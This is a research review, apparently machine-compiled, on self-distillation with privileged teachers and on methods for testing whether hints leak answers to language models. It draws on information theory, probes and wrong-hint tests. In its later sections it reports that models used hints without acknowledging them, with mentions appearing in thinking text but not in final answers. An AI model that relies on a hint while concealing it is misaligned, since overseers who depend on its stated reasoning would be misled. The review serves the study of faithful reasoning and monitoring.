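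They then reversed the direction of training. If $p$ is the student's probability for a token and $q$ the teacher's, they trained the student toward a target proportional to $p^2/q$, which favours tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. Accuracy rose sharply, and it rose almost as much when the teacher was given a solution to an unrelated problem. In the strongest version of the method, however, the answers grew longer until they all hit the length limit and accuracy fell to zero.

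These gains look less surprising next to the AIME 2024 scores (in percent) that Kaur and colleagues measured for the same models with thinking on.

| Model | Untrained, thinking off | Reversed training, thinking off | Untrained, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 41.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1 | 73.8 | 75.8 |

The two groups used slightly different length limits, so the comparison is rough. Still, reversed training came close to what each model could already do with the switch on, but did not exceed it. The training seems to have restored long reasoning in a mode that normally suppresses it.

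Clipping may also help explain why studies disagree about standard self-distillation. Zhao and colleagues clipped the loss, selected the best saved models, and found that the method improved the smallest Qwen3 model by 4.4 points. Kaur and colleagues used a different measure of distance and found a drop of 6.4 points on nearly the same tests.

### What this means for the benefit and the leak

The audits suggest that in competition mathematics the teacher mostly does not pass on what it learned from the solution, although developers hoped it would. A gain in the student's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned from the solution, unless the gain is smaller with an otherwise identical teacher that does not see the solution.

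If, as these results suggest, little of the solution's content reaches the student, the student is unlikely to be learning the answers themselves. The harm is better described as a leak of the teacher's confidence. He et al. found that relevant and irrelevant solutions shifted the teacher's scores in the same direction for more than 91 per cent of the tokens that both clearly affected, and that both made words such as "maybe" and "wait" less likely. Seeing any finished solution seems to make the teacher reason less. A rule that excluded only the answer from the teacher's prompt would leave much of this effect in place.

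He and colleagues go further and conclude that privileged teachers were never about teaching knowledge. This conclusion is too broad for experiments on one family of models, using mathematics problems and a single training seed. It also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the structure of the wrong problem brought no gain.

Privileged information may matter more when it contains something the student could not easily work out. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. The privileged information came from successful runs by the much larger DeepSeek V3.1. It was either the full list of tool calls, only the tool names, or a summary that the smaller model wrote for itself.

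In Penaloza and colleagues' main method, the same weights serve as both teacher and student. The teacher acts with the privileged information, and training rewards it for success and penalises it for straying far from what the student would do. The student then learns from the teacher's runs. On the travel task, Qwen3-8B succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.1 per cent with the best version of this method. A form of on-policy self-distillation that also used rewards reached 37.5 per cent, and on this task it worked best with the most detailed information. They did not test information from unrelated tasks, so some of the gain could have another source.

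### Leaked wording and bypassed reasoning

A student can show the influence of a hidden solution in two ways. It can leak wording about the solution but still do the reasoning. In the factoring problem, it might write "the reference solution begins with 3, so test 3", although it cannot see that solution, and then go through the primes in order. It can also bypass the reasoning by writing "try 17" without doing the search or mentioning a solution.

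Penaloza and colleagues measured leaked wording by searching each message for terms such as "privileged information", "secret", "correct tool calls" and "hint". They counted a run as leaking if any term appeared. In some experiments, they also subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence. The share of leaking runs rose during training with all three kinds of privileged information, and was highest when the model saw only the names of the tools.

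Penalising these mentions made no noticeable difference to performance. This is only weak evidence that the mentions were harmless, because the researchers report that the penalty did not reduce them substantially. The runs also came from the model acting as teacher, when it had privileged information to mention. When Penaloza and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a student, without that information, mentions did not increase over 300 training steps. However, a keyword detector would miss an agent that followed the hidden list of tool calls without mentioning it.

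In mathematics, student models sometimes refer to solutions they were not given. Zhao and colleagues found such references in 2.2 per cent of answers to new problems after standard self-distillation, and in 0.4 per cent when the teacher saw only the problem's structure. Even if every reference had turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy on those problems would have fallen by at most 2.2 percentage points. Losses as large as those Kaur and colleagues found must come mostly from something else, and bypassed reasoning is the more likely cause.

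Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, call the first fault "reference hallucinations" and the second "reconsideration suppression". For each, they find a corresponding direction in the model's internal activity, and they adjust the teacher along both directions while it scores the student's attempt. This makes the teacher less likely to cite the solution and more likely to reconsider a doubtful step. They do not adjust the student. After this training, the student's rates of both behaviours returned to those of the original model, and it was more accurate on competition problems than a student trained with an unadjusted teacher.

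## Testing whether a hint gives the answer away

To detect a leak, the trainer has to measure how much computation the hint saves the model, which ordinary information theory does not cover. Neither a keyword search nor a low training loss can rule out that the model used the hint to skip the reasoning.

### Information and computation

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Because the path-star prompt $x$ of Bachmann and Nagarajan already determines the leading node $v_1$, the node's entropy given the prompt is zero, and no hint $h$ can lower it further:

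$$I(v_1; h \mid x) = H(v_1 \mid x) - H(v_1 \mid x, h) = 0$$

This is true even if the hint is the leading node itself.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. In Shannon's terms, an intercepted message is highly informative about an opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. They instead limit the observer to a set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

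$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

The usable information in $X$, called predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which $X$ lowers this uncertainty. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this amount equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

For a hint, we need to know what it adds to the prompt. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to cover this:

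$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y\mid x) = H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x,h)$$

Suppose the earlier graph, with start 7, goal 5 and correct arm 7-1-8-2-5, is extended to five arms. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain predictors that can name the start's neighbours and make one backward lookup. One lookup from the goal gives 2, which does not show which neighbour is on that arm. The best such predictor gives each neighbour a probability of one fifth, so its uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits. If the hint is 8, one lookup gives 1 and no uncertainty remains. The hint therefore reduces this predictor's uncertainty by 2.32 bits, but it adds nothing for an unlimited predictor, which can already trace the arm back from the goal.

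The table gives the value of each hint, in bits, to predictors that can make different numbers of lookups.

| Lookups available | Uncertainty without a hint | Hint 1 | Hint 8 | Hint 2 | Hint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing $\mathcal{V}$ is harder for real models. Transformers can carry out the backward walk, since several training methods produce transformers that do. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all transformers of that size, the hint 8 again adds nothing, even though ordinary training produces a model that guesses. The definition uses the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$, whether or not training would find it, and Hewitt and colleagues note that it does not measure how efficiently a model learns. To measure leakage, $\mathcal{V}$ should contain only procedures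 that training finds readily. Nobody knows exactly what those are, so a lookup count is a rough substitute.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring learning. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a model with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The paper does not apply epiplexity to hints, and the measure probably would not identify a leak on its own. The area is small both for a model that quickly reaches its final loss by copying from a hint and for one that never gets past guessing.

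### Estimating what a hint adds

Hewitt and colleagues' method trains two matched predictors. In a test of a hint, one predictor would receive the prompt with the hint, and the other would receive the prompt with a blank placeholder. The difference between their losses on new examples estimates how much usable information the hint adds.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies this to text by joining the inputs. Offensive words gave BERT 0.490 bits of information about a post's label, and still gave 0.482 bits when BERT also received the post's sentiment, so they were not just a sign of negative sentiment.

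A good hint is informative too, so a high value does not prove that a hint leaks. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much explanations helped a model answer true-or-false questions. Relevant facts added 0.121 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). A sentence that merely stated the answer added 0.673 nats, which is more than five times as much and close to the maximum of 0.69.

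To correct for this, they train a very small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Such a model is unlikely to learn to reason, so the words it relies on are probably leaks. They then train the main model to ignore those words. The facts now scored 0.115, the facts with the answer added 0.119, and the answer alone 0.038. The correction works only if the small model can find the leak without seeing the question.

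### Predicting the answer from the hint alone

A hint-only probe is a model trained to predict the answer from the hint without seeing the problem. If it succeeds on new examples, the hint contains a cue to the answer. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the hint is safe. In the path-star task, a hint-only probe would do no better than chance at predicting the answer 1 from the hint 8, because the data generator picks the node numbers at random. But a model that also sees the edge list can get from 8 to 1 in one lookup.

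Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a data set with the same property in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together identified the label but neither did alone. A model can use this cue to answer perfectly, but only if it reads both sentences.

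They also found a milder case in real data. A model that read only the second sentence was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6 per cent, although the noun seems useless to a person. With the extra word, the model solved 15 per cent of the examples that the first test would have classed as hard.

A successful probe shows that a cue exists, but not that the model under study uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. The paper tests for use by moving the cue, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The equivalent test on the example graph is to replace the hint 8 with 9, from another arm, and see whether the model writes 3 instead of 1.

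### Removing the hint

If a hint will be absent in use, the most relevant test is to remove it, measure accuracy, and compare the result with that of a matched model trained on the same problems without hints. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, Thankaraj and colleagues' model trained with random spans was always right without a hint, while the model trained the ordinary way scored 0.20, which is chance. The first model had therefore learned something from the spans that it could use without them.

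On two arms of ten nodes, both models guessed without a hint, so the hints had neither helped nor harmed unaided performance. Comparing a model only with its own starting point is less reliable because it can hide a loss, as it would have with one of Lee and colleagues' models.

A model can also fail without a hint because it expects the hint's format. If it does better when it writes its own hint, it has learned to write useful hints but still depends on writing them. Testing the model only with hints from the user cannot distinguish these cases.

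Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure dependence without training a second model. They collect correct solutions $\tau$ that the model wrote with the hint, then calculate how probable the same solutions are under the model without it. The average difference is the hint reliance:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\ \text{correct}}\left[\log \pi(\tau\mid x,h) - \log \pi(\tau\mid x)\right]$$

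If the model succeeds with probability $p_h$ with the hint and $p$ without it, they prove that

$$p \geq p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

In the five-arm example, a model that can make one lookup always succeeds with the hint 8 and succeeds a fifth of the time without it. Its hint reliance is log 5, or 1.61 nats, which equals the 2.32 bits calculated earlier.

For an algebra problem, Xia and colleagues contrast the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that gives the factorisation. The second hint gives the model the critical step, so correct solutions are likely to depend on it more. Xia and colleagues train a separate model to write hints that correct solutions depend on only a little, but that still lead to a mixture of right and wrong answers.

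Their bound describes the current model and does not predict how much it will learn from the hint. In practice, they divide the reliance by the solution's length so that long solutions do not score higher merely for being long. The adjusted figure can rank hints but no longer gives the bound.

### Wrong hints and unspoken use

A wrong hint can show whether a model follows the hint or would have given the same answer without it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) defines the total effect of a hint as the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, minus the rate without it. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5 per cent of the time without a hint and 45 per cent of the time with a hint suggesting it, the total effect is 40 percentage points.

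Accuracy alone can hide this effect. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash correct and incorrect answers to 100 problems from each of four data sets. Some prompts attributed the answer to a respected professor. Others presented it as restricted data, with a note asking a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model. These are the results on AIME, in per cent:

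| Hint | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o mentions hint | Gemini accuracy | Gemini mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | – | 68.5 | – |
| Correct, from professor | 47.9 | 4.2 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Correct, restricted data | 70.8 | 3.1 | 92.5 | 5.7 |
| Wrong, from professor | 18.9 | 2.2 | 62.9 | 25.7 |
| Wrong, restricted data | 10.0 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 27.8 |

The professor's correct answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 30 points, but his wrong answers did not lower it. GPT-4o may still have followed the wrong answers, because it already got most of these problems wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. The total effect would count those replacements, but Marioriyad and colleagues do not report how often the models gave the wrong answer in the hint.

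The Gemini figures have a different problem, which is that accuracy is calculated only over responses in the required format. The professor's wrong answers cut the number of these responses from 73 to 35 out of 100, and the number that were correct fell from 50 to 22, a much larger drop than the fall in accuracy.

A wrong-hint test also needs plausible errors, because a model may reject an unlikely number and still copy a correct one. Marioriyad and colleagues made their wrong hints by multiplying the right answer by a random number between 0.1 and 10 and adding an offset. If users are meant to steer the model with hints, as with Trelawney, the designer may want it to follow a wrong hint.

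The models' accounts did not reliably show whether they had used a hint. When the correct answer appeared as restricted data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 53 percentage points, but only 3 per cent of its responses mentioned the hint. About half of its responses must therefore have depended on the hint without mentioning it. The note about deleting the line may have discouraged the model from mentioning the hint.

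Responses from both models mentioned hints more often when the answer appeared as an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out. When the expression was correct, 76 to 92 per cent of Gemini's responses mentioned the hint, compared with 7 to 39 per cent of GPT-4o's. The increase may mean only that the calculation appeared in the models' working, since the grader counted any engagement with the hint as a mention.

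Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a fairer measure, counting only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The 12 open-weight reasoning models tested acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. The rate also depends on how responses are graded. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same responses.

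Whether a model is found to mention a hint also depends on which part of its output is checked. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model's thinking text mentioned the hint but its final answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. Although a mention is good evidence that a model noticed the hint, the absence of one is weak evidence that the model did not use the hint.

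### An audit of hints about images

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model to write hints that help larger models answer multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-5 was given the correct answers when it wrote the training hints, but the small model writes new hints without them, so it can pass on only its own guess.

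A second GPT-5 step checked the training hints for leaks and other faults, such as overconfident wording. It revised 8.4 per cent of the first proposals, and the researchers discarded the 2.6 per cent of all proposals that still broke the rules. They then read 100 of the small model's new hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer. A sample of this size could still miss a problem that affects up to about 3 per cent of hints.

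They also trained probes to recover the answer without the image or the question. Given only the four options, the probes were right 24.6 to 27.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding the hint did not significantly improve accuracy, which ranged from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent.

These probes may have been too weak. The three printed example hints all contrast the correct option with the larger model's original mistake, such as "Tractor vs bike" for a man riding a tractor. A reader who noticed this pattern could narrow four options to two. The pattern may be less common in other hints, since these examples are all successful repairs. But a probe that cannot match a hint to the options would miss it.

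In a stronger test, the larger models received the question, the options and the hint, but no image. The table shows accuracy in per cent on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes.

| Model | No image or hint | Hint only | Image only | Image and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.8 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.0 | 53.5 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.7 | 54.4 | 84.4 | 88.1 |

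Hou and colleagues emphasise that accuracy without the image stays far below accuracy with it, but this mostly shows that the image matters. A more useful comparison is how much the hint raises accuracy with and without the image. The hint helps Claude and Gemini more when the image is present, but it adds 3.75 points for GPT-5 Nano either way. These figures alone therefore do not rule out a text cue as the source of GPT-5 Nano's gain on this data set. On the other three data sets, the hint helped GPT-5 Nano much more with the image than without it.

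The small model's mistakes on A-OKVQA provided a natural test of whether its hints gave away its answers. On the questions it got wrong, the larger models chose the same wrong option 20 to 26 per cent of the time with its hints and 23 to 28 per cent without them. This is good evidence that the hints did not simply pass on its answers.

In another control, the small model wrote its hint from a different image, and the gains disappeared. The hints therefore depend on the image, but this does not rule out leakage, because a hint that gave away an answer based on the wrong image would not help either.

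### A procedure for setting an exclusion rule

The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence so far. None of the studies proposes or tests it as a whole.

1. **List the candidates.** Write down every token or passage that could go into the hint. On the example path, these are 1, 8, 2 and 5.
2. **Count the steps to the target.** Use the cheapest method available to a model that has both the prompt and the hint. The four nodes are zero, one, two and three backward lookups from the leading node. In prose, where nobody can count the steps, compare a small model's loss on the target with and without each candidate.
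3. **Remove candidates that leave the task whole or make it trivial.** On the example path, this removes 5 and 1. If the model must also predict the hint, count the steps needed to find it as well. A few trivial examples may do no harm in a mixture, so treat this as a starting rule.
4. **Test without the hint.** Train one model with the rule, one with unrestricted hints and one with no hints, using the same problems and amount of training. Test all three on new, full-sized problems without hints.

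If the first model does best, the rule is useful. If the first two do equally well, the rule is unnecessary for that task. Thankaraj and colleagues found that allowing the goal in the span brought no further improvement. If neither of the first two models beats the one trained without hints, they have learned nothing from the hints that helps once the hints are removed. A wrong-hint test can then show whether they learned to follow the hints instead.
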